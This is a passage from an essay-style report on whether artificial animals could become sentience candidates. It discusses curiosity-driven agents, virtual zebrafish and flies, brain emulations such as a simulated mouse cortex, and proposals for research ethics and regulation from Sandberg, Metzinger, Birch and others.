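An agent with this reward seeks out whatever surprises it. Another option is to reward learning progress, the amount by which the current model predicts better than an older copy of itself. If the older copy predicts *q* and the current one predicts *p*, the reward is

*r* = (*x* − *q*)² − (*x* − *p*)²

Suppose the agent can push a ball, which always gives a reading of 1, or toss a coin, which gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Its first prediction for the ball is 0, and each push moves the prediction halfway to the truth. For the coin, no prediction is better than 0.5, so suppose it has settled on that. If the older copy is the model just before its latest correction, the rewards are:

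| Try | Ball, prediction error | Ball, learning progress | Coin, prediction error | Coin, learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 |

From the third try onwards, an agent rewarded for prediction error gets more reward from the coin, so it will keep tossing it forever. A more realistic agent might stop in front of a television that shows only static, which researchers call the white noise problem. Rewarding learning progress instead solves this, because the agent can't get any better at predicting static. But that reward also fades as the agent masters its surroundings, so it won't keep doing any one thing for long.

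### A virtual zebrafish that gives up

Keller and colleagues wanted a form of curiosity that produces stable behaviour like an animal's. They took their example from an experiment on zebrafish larvae by Yu Mu and colleagues (2019). A larva normally swims against a current to stay in place, and it judges its movement by what it sees. The experimenters held the larva's head still and showed it moving stripes that its swimming did not affect. It struggled for a while, gave up, and later tried again. Certain neurons signalled each failed attempt, and astrocytes, another type of brain cell, added up these signals and shut swimming down once enough had accumulated.

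The virtual fish is a chain of six segments with five motorised joints and a low-resolution camera. It first swam freely, with an ordinary reward for reaching a target ahead of it and the chance to rest once it arrived. This taught its world model how swimming normally changes what it sees. The researchers then froze that model, fixed the fish's head in place and let it train a new world model there. The mismatch *m* is the squared difference between the two models' predictions, and the intrinsic reward is

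*r* = |*m̄* − *m*|

where *m̄* is a running average of the mismatch. The reward is high when the mismatch changes, so it pays the fish to alternate between swimming, when the old model's expectations fail, and resting, when they hold. The reward also doesn't fade, because the old model never changes.

Within 10 million simulation steps, the virtual fish was switching between effort and passivity as real larvae do. Virtual fish with four other kinds of curiosity, including those based on prediction error and learning progress, ended up always active or always passive. Keller and colleagues also compared the network with recordings of about 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes. The network predicted a real fish's activity nearly as well as another real fish's activity did, so they conclude that it passes the NeuroAI Turing Test on these data.

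That is an impressive fit to a narrow piece of behaviour. The comparison used activity averaged around the moments when the fish switched state, and this average is almost identical across real larvae. The reward was also built to mirror the biological mechanism. The researchers say the mismatch represents the neurons that signal failure, and the running average represents the astrocytes. A separate penalty for effort encouraged the fish to try being passive. The result supports their explanation of how larvae give up, but it provides little evidence about curiosity in general.

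It also has little to do with play. Living fish may well play. *Gills Just Want to Have Fun* mentions three cichlids that repeatedly knocked over self-righting thermometers. The virtual zebrafish instead copies an animal that finds its efforts useless. This isn't good evidence of misery either, since even a decapitated cockroach will stop trying to escape a shock it can't avoid, as Chittka and colleagues point out.

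In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (October 2026), the same group tested 20 intrinsic motivation methods on a virtual fruit fly. Every tenth of a second, the agent chose one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning or grooming. The researchers compared it with nine real flies that walked on a ball in the dark. With nine of the 20 methods, the virtual fly either never turned or turned in only one direction. The best match came from a method that rewards an agent for developing several distinct habits, so that an observer could tell from what the agent senses which habit it is following. This method doesn't reward curiosity. The habits' preferences for left or right covered nearly the same range as those of the real flies. A reward for surprise may therefore not be what makes animals explore.

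### Applying the criteria to a curious agent

A curious agent that pushes a ball meets Burghardt's first criterion, because pushing the ball does nothing for its survival. But most curious agents can't starve or die, so everything they do meets the criterion. It therefore can't separate play from the rest of their behavior, the way it separates an animal's play from useful activities like foraging.

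Exploration can also be mistaken for play. Animals lose interest in exploring an object as it becomes familiar, whereas the bees rolled balls more over the first few days and less later. In the table, the reward for prediction error falls from the start, as interest does in exploration. The reward for learning progress could rise and then fall if the agent were at first too clumsy to learn anything, so it is a better candidate for producing play.

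A curious agent meets the second criterion by design. The criterion requires only one of the listed qualities, and the agent's behaviour is rewarding in itself because a programmer wrote a formula that makes it so. Galpayage Dona's team needed an experiment with coloured chambers to find out that the same was true of bees. Running that experiment on a curious agent would only confirm that the formula works. The virtual zebrafish meets the criterion less clearly, since it first learned to swim for an ordinary reward.

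The third requires a contrast with serious behaviour, which most curious agents lack. A puppy's play bite is recognisable as play partly because dogs also bite in earnest. The virtual fly can't groom playfully, because its grooming is a fixed replay of a real fly's movements. It could combine its seven actions in an unusual order, but this would meet the requirement only if it had a usual order that it followed when something was at stake.

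Researchers can measure whether an agent repeats a behaviour without doing it rigidly. The bees' rolls lasted from 0.4 to 31 seconds and followed different routes. An agent stuck in front of static would probably fail this test because, like a bear pacing its cage, it repeats itself rigidly. An agent rewarded for learning might abandon a behaviour before repeating it much. The method that best matched the flies does better because it also rewards the agent for choosing actions unpredictably.

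No current curious agent described here meaningfully meets the fifth criterion, because an agent can't be relaxed if it can't be hungry, ill or frightened. The virtual zebrafish comes closest to having a state of this kind, but it is not a relaxed one, since the fish's head is fixed in place for its whole life.

So these agents explore, but they don't yet play in Burghardt's sense.

### Play without feeling

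Engineers could add what is missing. Keramati and Gutkin's formula already gives an agent bodily needs, and a designer could add learning progress to its reward. In the earlier example, food gave a reward of 2.92 to a hungry agent and 0.82 to one that was nearly full. If a new ball gives a reward of 1, an agent that takes the larger reward will eat when it is hungry and go to the ball when it is nearly full. It would stop playing when food is short, as the rhesus monkeys did, without having to be trained to. If it also had predators to flee and rivals to fight, it would have serious behaviour for its play to differ from.

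This makes play harder to build than wound-guarding, which may need only an injury and a penalty. But the extra work lies in adding needs, dangers and a wider range of behaviour, all of which can run on value signals. The designer never has to add pleasure, and doing something for its own sake, the part of play that seems most closely tied to pleasure, is the easiest part to program. The absence of feeling is therefore no more of an obstacle to producing play than to producing the other markers, and if the designer starts with a curiosity reward, that reward already explains most of the play. Copying recordings of playful rats would be easier still, and the gaming problem would then apply in full.

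Play would be better evidence of sentience in an agent whose designer had not built in curiosity. Suppose some of Birch's simulated insects, which evolve in a virtual world, began to spend energy on pushing balls around when they were young, safe and well fed. Evolution would then have produced an internal reward for play that nobody had programmed, as researchers assume it did in bees. Researchers would still have to find out whether that reward felt like anything to the insects, and they could not use the kind of opioid evidence that makes the case for rats much stronger.

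## Where between worm and primate would artificial animals become sentience candidates?

Zador and colleagues want researchers to build AI that matches worms first, then flies, fish and rodents, and finally primates. The case for sentience is much stronger for some of these animals than for others, so concern about the artificial versions might start at a particular stage. Birch regards all adult vertebrates and all adult insects as sentience candidates, so policy should not ignore the possibility that they are sentient. He ranks nematode worms, insect larvae and larval fish one step lower, as investigation priorities.

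### How Birch ranks the living animals

The ranking depends on which parts of the brain sentience requires. Birch arranges the theories that he thinks policymakers must take seriously into five positions:

| What sentience requires | Animals that could be sentient |
|---|---|
| Brain mechanisms found only in primates | Primates |
| The neocortex | Mammals |
| The neocortex, or another structure that does the same job | Mammals, probably birds, perhaps others |
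| The midbrain | All vertebrates, including fish |
| The midbrain, or another structure that does the same job | All vertebrates, and insects |

Birch said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he would not give any single theory more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. But a sentience candidate needs only a realistic possibility of being sentient, and he thinks the midbrain theories are credible enough to give fish and insects that possibility.

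Even lampreys, which belong to the oldest surviving branch of vertebrates, have the relevant midbrain structures. Most of the behavioural evidence comes from trout, goldfish and zebrafish, so the case for lampreys and sharks is almost entirely anatomical. Birch considers including them a judgement call. Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who also placed the basis of emotion below the cortex, remained agnostic about all fish. He wanted to see whether electrically stimulating the right regions made fish behave in ways that matched his seven basic emotions, but nobody has done those experiments.

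Insects are a harder case because some seem indifferent to severe injuries. Entomologists have watched a locust go on feeding while a mantis ate it, and insects with a crushed foot keep putting as much force on it as before. Birch suggests that clusters of neurons in the thorax and abdomen may deal with injuries locally while the brain evaluates other things. But insects respond strongly to heat. When Matilda Gibbons and colleagues put feeders on heated pads, bumblebees accepted a hotter pad if they expected sweeter sugar water there.

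Researchers have tested very few insect species in this way, but Birch counts all adult insects as sentience candidates because they all have a central complex, which Barron and Klein argue serves the same function as the vertebrate midbrain. He thinks it would be a double standard to accept lampreys on the basis of shared anatomy but not beetles. It would also be consistent to count neither as a candidate, and he accepts that another panel of experts might do that.

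Larvae rank lower because an insect's central complex is not fully developed until adulthood, and little is known about when a fish's midbrain starts to work as an adult's does. A five-day-old zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, a hundredth of the adult number, but it already shows many of the adult's pain-related behaviours. Worms rank low because what they sense at the moment seems to drive their behaviour directly. Birch doesn't treat their small nervous systems as evidence against sentience, since nobody knows whether a nervous system can be too small for it.

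In *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, Birch lists the neuroscientists Edmund Rolls, Joseph LeDoux and Hakwan Lau among current sceptics. Rolls links experience to a sophisticated kind of thought that may need a primate's prefrontal cortex. If he is right, only the last stage of Zador's series imitates a sentient animal. This is a serious view, but someone would have to be almost certain of it to rule out fish as sentience candidates.

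### Three scales for a copy

Artificial animals can't be ranked as candidates for sentience just by ranking the animals they copy. Mice are much stronger candidates for sentience than flies, but a clockwork mouse is no more likely to feel anything than a clockwork fly. We need to ask separately how likely the original animal is to be sentient, how much of its nervous system the copy reproduces, and how capable the copy is.

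*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes between simulations, which match what a system does, and emulations, which do so by reproducing the causes inside it at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If you ask the model about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there wasn't one. By these definitions, the virtual rodent trained on motion capture is a simulation.

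The table below applies the three scales to five animals. Its neuron counts show how much there is to copy, but they are a poor guide to sentience. The human cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet people born without a cerebellum can develop normally apart from having trouble controlling their movements.

| Animal | Neurons | Leading artificial version by late 2026 | Rank of the living animal | Nervous system copied | What the copy can do |
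|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | BAAIWorm | Investigation priority | 136 neurons, in fine detail | Crawl in zigzags towards an attractive chemical |
| Adult fruit fly | About 170,000 | The embodied fly of Minnick and colleagues | Candidate | Nearly all neurons and their mapped connections, in simple form | Find odours, and learn to avoid one |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | The virtual fish of Keller and colleagues | Investigation priority | None neuron by neuron; a trained network | Switch between swimming and giving up |
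| Adult mouse | About 70 million | A simulated cortex, and a separate forelimb | Candidate | About 10 million neurons, with estimated wiring | The cortex has no body; the forelimb reaches |
| Adult macaque | About 6 billion | Networks trained on arm tasks | Candidate | None neuron by neuron | Reach and make similar arm movements |

### A mouse cortex on a supercomputer

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, run on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo led the work. According to Yamazaki's university (University of Electro-Communications, 2025), the model has almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions.

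Arkhipov told GeekWire that each neuron is a branching tree of hundreds of compartments, so the simulation can follow the voltage along its branches, while the fly models give each neuron a single voltage. Fugaku takes up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, which Arkhipov considers fast for a model this detailed. At that speed, an hour-long test of whether a mouse prefers the chamber where it received a painkiller would take 32 hours.

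The simulated cortex couldn't take such a test because it has no body, its connections don't change with experience, and it receives no detailed sensory input. The animation published in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* shows it at rest.

Its wiring is also partly guesswork. The largest part of a mouse's brain mapped synapse by synapse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. The team instead built the model from databases of cell types and connections between regions. Arkhipov also told GeekWire that getting such a model to run doesn't show that it is accurate or complete.

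The 60 million neurons that the model leaves out include the entire midbrain. If a midbrain theory is right, the model lacks the part that matters most. The model fares better under cortical theories, but a living cortex depends on the brainstem, which includes the midbrain, to keep it awake. Brainstem damage can put a person into a coma.

Birch proposes a rule for a similar case, neural organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. An organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. By this rule, the Fugaku cortex would not be a candidate.

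The lack of a body is a weaker reason for that verdict. The philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini have raised the possibility of "islands of awareness", brain tissue that has experiences even though it can't sense or act. Birch takes this possibility seriously. He also doubts that a real body provides anything a rich enough virtual world couldn't.

### Limbs of mice and monkeys

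Simulated mouse bodies are at an earlier stage. The forelimb simulated by Leonardis and colleagues reaches the way a thirsty mouse does, but a trained network controls it, not a copy of a mouse's brain.

Work on primates also concentrates on arms. Monkeys in laboratories reach from a central point to one of several targets, or turn a pedal by hand, while researchers record from the motor cortex. Almani and colleagues describe how modellers train artificial networks on the same tasks and compare the networks' activity with the monkeys'. Newer models connect such networks to simulated muscles and bones. The review lists performing several tasks, cognitively rich behaviour and circuits that span several brain regions as unsolved problems.

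Almani and colleagues also note that researchers have mapped many brainstem circuits in great detail in mice, but have hardly studied how populations of brainstem neurons behave in primates. This gap matters more for sentience than for movement. The macaque is the strongest candidate of the five animals because all five of Birch's positions allow for sentience in macaques, but its artificial versions are little more than an arm and a network that moves it.

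Arkhipov expects that the Fugaku supercomputer has enough computing power to simulate a whole macaque brain, but he says that a realistic model would need far more experimental data.

### Are the weakest candidates the easiest to copy?

In the table, copies seem most complete for the animals least likely to be sentient. Cost is one reason to expect this. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the worm's nervous system cost $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a larval zebrafish would cost $10 million, a mouse $7 billion and a macaque $600 billion. Real costs for mammals would probably be higher, because their neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes.

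But flies are an exception to this pattern. Adult flies are stronger sentience candidates than worms or larval fish, yet Minnick and colleagues simulated nearly all of a fly's neurons, while BAAIWorm contains fewer than half of a worm's. Larval zebrafish have fewer neurons than flies, and researchers have scanned several whole larval brains, but they were still correcting the maps in 2025. An animal is easy to copy mainly because it has a small nervous system and neuroscientists have studied it for years, and neither has much to do with whether it can suffer.

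It is also hard to say which copy is most complete. BAAIWorm divides each neuron into tiny compartments and includes 14 types of ion channel, the pores that carry electric current into and out of a cell. The fly model has many more neurons but gives them all the same electrical properties. Zanichelli and colleagues rated brain models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. Even a perfect wiring diagram might be the wrong target, since 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

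The more detailed copies all leave out some of the biology most closely tied to feeling. Worms have more than 300 neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation included them as of 2025. The fly model and the Fugaku cortex omit neuromodulators, including those that act when an animal is hungry.

The first artificial candidate for sentience need not be a copy of the most advanced animal. A virtual fly could be more likely to be sentient than a virtual mouse, even if real flies are less likely to be sentient than real mice. To roughly estimate a copy's chance of being sentient, we can multiply three probabilities: that the original is sentient, that the copy reproduces whatever makes it so, and that a computer program can be sentient at all. Suppose we put these at 98, 1 and 50 per cent for the Fugaku simulation of a mouse cortex. The result is about 0.5 per cent.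 For a virtual fly with a working central complex, we might put them at 30, 20 and 50 per cent, which gives 3 per cent, six times as high. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the chance that a copy might be sentient in some way that its original is not.

Under Birch's simpler test for emulations, a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse would be a sentience candidate if it showed the same behaviour that made the living animal one. He grants that sentience might depend on processes too small to affect behaviour, but thinks we should not risk assuming that it does. A perfect emulation of a worm would not qualify at present, because living worms don't. If new experiments made living worms candidates, faithful emulations of them would have to be considered candidates too.

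By this test, the first artificial candidate will probably be an adult insect. A fly is small enough to copy, and Birch already considers the case for its sentience strong enough to make it a candidate. The present virtual fly falls well short because its central complex barely works and it has no needs.

### Sentient without being intelligent

In Proposal 22 of his book, Birch warns that intelligence and sentience may not occur together in AI. His example is emulated animal brains, which could be sentient "without necessarily displaying impressive intelligence". A perfect emulation of a fly would be only as intelligent as a fly. It could not hold a conversation or load a dishwasher, and Birch fears that people would therefore dismiss its possible suffering.

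The language models that now control humanoid robots are far more capable than any copy in the table, but their developers did not model them on any animal's nervous system. Max Schons, who led the work on the brain emulation report, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that these models replicate some human behaviour without using the brain's architecture. If people judged sentience by capability, they would worry about these models but not about the fly.

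Birch sees one connection between intelligence and sentience, which is that clever animals have more ways to show they are sentient. An octopus, for example, can learn where to find pain relief. Such behaviour is weaker evidence in artificial animals because of the gaming problem, but they still need some capabilities to be tested. The Fugaku cortex can't do anything, so it provides no behavioural evidence either way.

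Rolls would accept only half of Proposal 22. If experience requires sophisticated thought, as he suggests, then a highly intelligent machine might still feel nothing, but no emulated fly could be sentient. Most of the theories on Birch's list don't require such thought, so the proposal seems right as a guide to what we should look for.

### Would there be a sharp threshold?

Becoming a sentience candidate is different from becoming sentient. An artificial animal becomes a candidate when the evidence is good enough, and reasonable people will disagree about when that is. Whether sentience begins at a definite point depends on the animal, and even someone who had all the evidence might not know the answer.

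Birch once found it unbelievable that evolution could have produced a conscious animal from parents that were not conscious at all, but he now doubts that reaction. Even if consciousness began abruptly, rich experience need not have appeared in one generation. The first experience might have been almost empty (Ginsburg and Jablonka compare it to white noise), and evolution could have added content gradually.

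Theories of consciousness differ on how sharp the boundary is. Global workspace theory suggests a blurred one, because nobody can say exactly how widely a brain must broadcast information before the broadcast counts as global. Lau's theory, in which a second system tags sensory signals as reliable or unreliable, suggests a sharper one. Birch compares this tagging to checked luggage, which either has a tag or doesn't.

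Some philosophers argue that borderline experience is impossible because we can't imagine it. If you try, you may think of a sound so faint that you aren't sure you heard it, but hearing a very faint sound is still definitely an experience. Birch, following Schwitzgebel, replies that imagining what an experience is like always produces a definite experience in the person imagining it, so our failure to imagine a borderline case is not evidence about whether one could exist.

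Engineers could create borderline cases on purpose. They could take an artificial rat with a workspace and weaken the connections that broadcast the workspace's contents by 1 per cent at a time. If workspace theory is right, there may be no particular step at which the rat's experience stops. There may be such a step if Lau is right, but watching the rat might not reveal it, because the rat's behaviour need not change suddenly at that point.

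Developers improve a virtual fly by adding one part at a time, such as a working compass, an energy store or the chemistry of hunger. The fly could become a sentience candidate during that work, long before anyone has built a complete virtual fish. Developers are therefore unlikely to face the question of sentience only when they move from one species to the next.

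## What do researchers owe to artificial animals?

Developers could turn a virtual fly into a sentience candidate by adding a few parts, and no animal-research law would require them to tell anyone. They would owe the fly nothing if it felt nothing, but at least some of the care people owe living animals if it could suffer. Philosophers have proposed rules for the period when nobody can tell whether such a fly can suffer, ranging from creating a new job to imposing a worldwide ban.

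### What animal-research law covers

The main European law on animal experiments, Directive 2010/63/EU, protects living non-human vertebrates, including larvae that can feed themselves, and living cephalopods. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects much the same animals. Under both laws, researchers need permission for any procedure that may hurt an animal at least as much as a needle does. Neither law protects a simulated rat, which isn't alive, or a living fruit fly, which is neither a vertebrate nor a cephalopod.

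These laws even encourage researchers to switch to simulations. *Small animal biomagnetism applications* (2022) summarises the rules on replacement, reduction and refinement. Researchers may experiment on animals only if no other method, such as a computer model, would give the result, and they must use as few animals as possible and treat them as humanely as possible. *IUMENTA* (2024), which describes software for building "digital twins" of animals, lists simulated drug trials among their uses. A laboratory that moves its injury experiments from rats to software therefore escapes the licensing system. That is right for today's virtual rodent, which can't be injured, but the laws don't specify when a simulation would start to need protection.

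American law has gaps even for living animals. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the animals that laboratories use most. He also quotes the philosopher John Basl's observation that research on artificial consciousness has no oversight designed to protect its subjects. According to *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), the ethics rules for human subjects don't clearly cover simulated people, partly because a clinic or employer that runs such a simulation may not be doing research. Someone who puts a virtual fly in a video game may not be doing research either.

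Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. These laws needn't prevent welfare protection for AI, since rats have some protection without being legal persons.

### Sandberg's principle

Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who used to simulate neural networks, turned off his computer one evening and realised he was deleting one of those networks. He decided that it was simpler than the bacteria he squashed by walking across the floor, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

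*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. As BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* reports the principle, experimenters should presume that an emulation may have the same mental life as the animal it copies and treat it as they would treat that animal. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, so it is better to be safe than sorry. Experimenters could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. A later talk, *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), calls for an ethics of virtual laboratory animals.

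This principle is easy to apply to a complete emulation. If an ethics panel would refuse an experiment on a mouse, researchers shouldn't run it on an emulated mouse. The principle is much harder to apply to a partial copy, such as the simulated mouse cortex in Japan, and it doesn't apply at all to the virtual rodent trained on motion capture, which copies a rat's movements but not its brain.

Treating an artificial rat like a real one would also give it no protection in a country where laboratory rats have none. Birch raises the same objection to Susan Schneider's proposal to give any AI that might be conscious the same legal protection as other sentient beings. He therefore wants stronger laws that apply to both animals and machines.

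Sandberg also argues that someone who pinches an emulated mouse's tail acts on the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real one. This may be a good reason not to torment a virtual pet for fun, but it hardly applies to a script that runs thousands of trials overnight.

### Metzinger's moratorium

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a global ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he argues that nobody should risk a dramatic and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could one day far outnumber people. We can't calculate the risk because we have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to anything but brains. Metzinger thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it. The ban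 could end earlier or later, depending on new research.

Metzinger thinks a machine doesn't need to be intelligent to suffer. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he suggests that the first conscious machines might be like severely impaired infants, with many defects that they would themselves experience. This is a realistic worry for artificial animals. In Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly, most of the smell cells fired constantly until the researchers corrected the model. A similar fault in the pain pathways of a sentient artificial rat could leave it in agony for its whole life.

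Metzinger lists four conditions he considers necessary for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, represent some of its states as bad, and be unable to distance itself from them. Engineers who blocked any one of these conditions would prevent suffering. But they would need the kind of theory Metzinger says we lack to check whether they had succeeded. He also concedes that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to create it.

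Birch takes the proposal seriously and asks whether you would go back to the 1950s, if you could, to stop the breeding of very fast-growing chickens and their intensive farming in large warehouses. Suffering on that scale is much easier to prevent than to stop once an industry depends on it.

His main objection is that nobody knows which research to ban. Metzinger's ban covers researchers who "knowingly" take a risk, so it exempts those who don't believe they are taking one, although a drunk driver who thinks he is driving safely is still reckless. A ban on only the clearest routes to sentience would cover neuron-by-neuron emulations of animals that are sentience candidates, artificially evolved nervous systems and minimal global workspaces, but not language models. Those targets are odd for AI as a whole but quite sensible for artificial animals, since emulation and artificial evolution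 are two of the main ways to make them sentient.

Birch sees little commercial value in emulating animals' nervous systems, so a narrow ban on such emulations might do industry little harm. It would harm science more, because researchers can manipulate an emulation far more precisely than a living brain. The ban could also delay the replacement of live animals in experiments.

### Birch's run-ahead principle

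Birch proposes that regulation should "run ahead" of the technology, with rules that are always stricter than present systems warrant, to allow for what could credibly come next. He worries that the first artificial sentience candidate might arrive as suddenly as the atomic bomb did for people outside the Manhattan Project, before society has discussed how to treat it.

The principle doesn't determine how strict the rules should be. Birch suggests a licensing scheme for companies that try to create sentience candidates or whose work carries even a small risk of creating one. A company would get a licence only if it signed up to an enforceable code of practice. His tentative draft has four requirements:

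- The company explains how the benefits of the work, such as replacing animal research, might balance the risks.
- An independent panel evaluates the explanation.
- The company immediately publishes any behaviour that would count as a marker of sentience in an animal.
- It discloses what work it is doing, and how many artificial sentience candidates it is producing and of what kinds.

He models his proposal on British animal research, where panel members read confidential plans but may not share them. The requirement to publish markers would produce many false alarms, since a virtual rat trained on recordings of injured rats will limp whether or not it feels anything. Outside researchers could identify these if the company also published its training data.

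Birch admits that his scheme, like the ban, has no clear boundary. But a code of practice is much less burdensome than a ban, so it does less harm if it covers too much. He proposes the scheme for citizens' assemblies to debate.

### Assess and prepare

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) recommend milder steps in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, with no commitment to halt anything. They say AI companies should acknowledge that AI welfare is a serious issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. Each leading company should also appoint a welfare officer, who could see internal information and make recommendations but not set policy alone.

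Its main example is language models, but it suggests that the steps may be more urgent for systems that don't look or act like people, because we are more likely to overlook such systems. Virtual flies and rats fit that description. For oversight, the report considers adapting the committees that review animal experiments, but notes that many researchers find them needlessly burdensome and many ethicists find them too permissive.

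A company could follow all this advice and still run every experiment it had planned. Long and colleagues, including Birch, call these steps necessary but far from sufficient.

### The case against concern

Kaczmarek (2026), in *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that in the short term we are more likely to go wrong by attributing too much moral status to AI than too little. This challenges the common assumption that when we are unsure whether something matters morally, it is safer to include it. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who defends biological naturalism, warns that caring about systems that feel nothing would divert attention and resources from people and animals. But he also thinks that ignoring systems that seem conscious could brutalise us.

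*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects Metzinger's argument more directly, as a category error. If software is the wrong kind of thing to have feelings, there is nothing to ban. But the two sides disagree about whether it is, and a precaution can make sense even if the sceptics are probably right.

The worry that protecting artificial animals would divert care from real ones is a good objection to burdensome precautions. A ban on simulating animals, for example, could prolong experiments on rats, which certainly suffer, to protect programs that probably don't. But the worry hardly applies to keeping a log of what a laboratory does to its simulations, because that takes little time or money.

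### A million injury trials

Suppose a laboratory wants to run a million one-hour trials on a simulated rat, each injuring its paw and testing a treatment. The alternative is to injure 200 live rats for two weeks each. These numbers are invented, but a real decision would also depend on how many injuries each option involves and how long they last.

The live rats would spend 67,200 hours injured, and the simulated rat a million hours, or about 114 years. Assume that an injured hour is equally bad for both if the simulated rat is sentient. The simulation then involves less expected suffering as long as

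*p* < *nT* / *Nt*

where *p* is the probability that the simulated rat is sentient, *n* is the number of live rats spared, *T* is how long each would have been injured, *N* is the number of trials and *t* is the length of a trial. Here the limit is 67,200 divided by 1,000,000, or about 6.7 per cent.

If each trial lasted a minute, the simulated rat would be injured for only about 16,700 hours in total, and the simulation would involve less suffering even if the rat were certainly sentient. So the laboratory may be able to make its experiment acceptable by shortening the trials, without settling any dispute about consciousness. Not everyone will accept adding up hours this way, since a few hours of agony may be worse than many hours of mild pain.

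The number of live rats spared is the most doubtful figure. Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter* describes the hope that scientists could study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. But simulated trials are so easy to run that most of the million would probably be ones nobody would have run on rats. Researchers also need live animals to build the simulation and check its predictions. If the million trials spared only 20 rats, the limit would fall to 0.67 per cent.

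In pain research, a simulation becomes more troubling as it becomes more useful. A crude simulation can't replace rats in tests of pain drugs because it can't predict whether a drug will relieve their pain, but one accurate enough to do so might have to reproduce much of what makes pain matter to them. Other research can avoid this problem by leaving out the pain system, as Sandberg suggests, for example when a laboratory is studying how a limp changes the load on a rat's joints.

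The positions would require quite different things if the simulated rat were an accurate emulation:

| Position | What the laboratory would have to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Metzinger | Wait until 2050, unless research ends the ban sooner | The laboratory injures live rats or gives up the research |
| Sandberg | Run only trials that would be acceptable on live rats, or prevent the pain | Far fewer trials, and little research on pain itself |
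| Birch | Get a licence, justify the trials to a panel and report their number | Delay and less secrecy |
| Long and colleagues | Estimate the chance of sentience and have a plan for acting on it | Staff time |
| Sceptics | Nothing special | If they are wrong, up to 114 years of suffering |

They would disagree much less about today's virtual rodent. It isn't an emulation, it can't be injured, and its makers have no reason to think they risk creating consciousness, so even Metzinger's ban would probably allow the trials.

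### The virtual flies of September 2026

The people who put a fly's connectome into video games in September 2026 had no panel to consult. According to APPSO's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), the craze began on 5 September with a *Minecraft* fly by Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, whose post got tens of millions of views. In the most controversial experiment, AI researcher Nico Christie altered the pathways involved in courtship in a simulated male fly and observed how its neural responses changed.

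Some people were uneasy, and Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault and Smith both dismissed the idea that anyone had uploaded a fly. Even if they were right, they offered this reassurance only after the experiments. Nobody was responsible for checking beforehand or for saying which changes to the simulation would require a new assessment.

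Birch's licences would not have helped much, because they are for companies, and anyone can download the connectome. Its publishers could attach conditions to the download, though these would be hard to enforce.

The episode also supports the sceptics' worry about misplaced concern. Biologists can alter the courtship of living flies without a licence under the European directive, even though those flies are much more likely to have feelings than the fly in *Minecraft*.

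Some advocates of virtual insects take the issue seriously. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) argues that an accurate emulation may well have some form of consciousness, and it calls for an ethical framework before anyone emulates a human. It supports the claim about consciousness with integrated information theory, an odd choice because leading proponents of that theory deny that a program on an ordinary computer could be conscious.

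### Practical measures

A laboratory could adopt several of these ideas now:

| Measure | Who proposed it | How it would apply to artificial animals |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Birch asks for the number and kind of sentience candidates | Also record each injury and how long it lasts |
| Limits on damage signals | Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers or no pain system | End a trial once it has produced the data it needs |
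| Limits on copies | None of these authors sets a number | Apply the rule of reduction, and run no more copies than the experiment needs |
| Review triggers | Birch wants markers published at once | Review the project again when developers add bodily needs, lasting injuries or learning after training |
| A responsible person | Long and colleagues | Someone outside the project who can see the logs |

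Somebody would also have to enforce such rules. Chomanski emphasises how vulnerable an emulated animal would be, since its operator would control everything it needs and could alter or erase its mind at will. An emulated rat couldn't complain, or earn money and hire a company to protect it, as an emulated person might.

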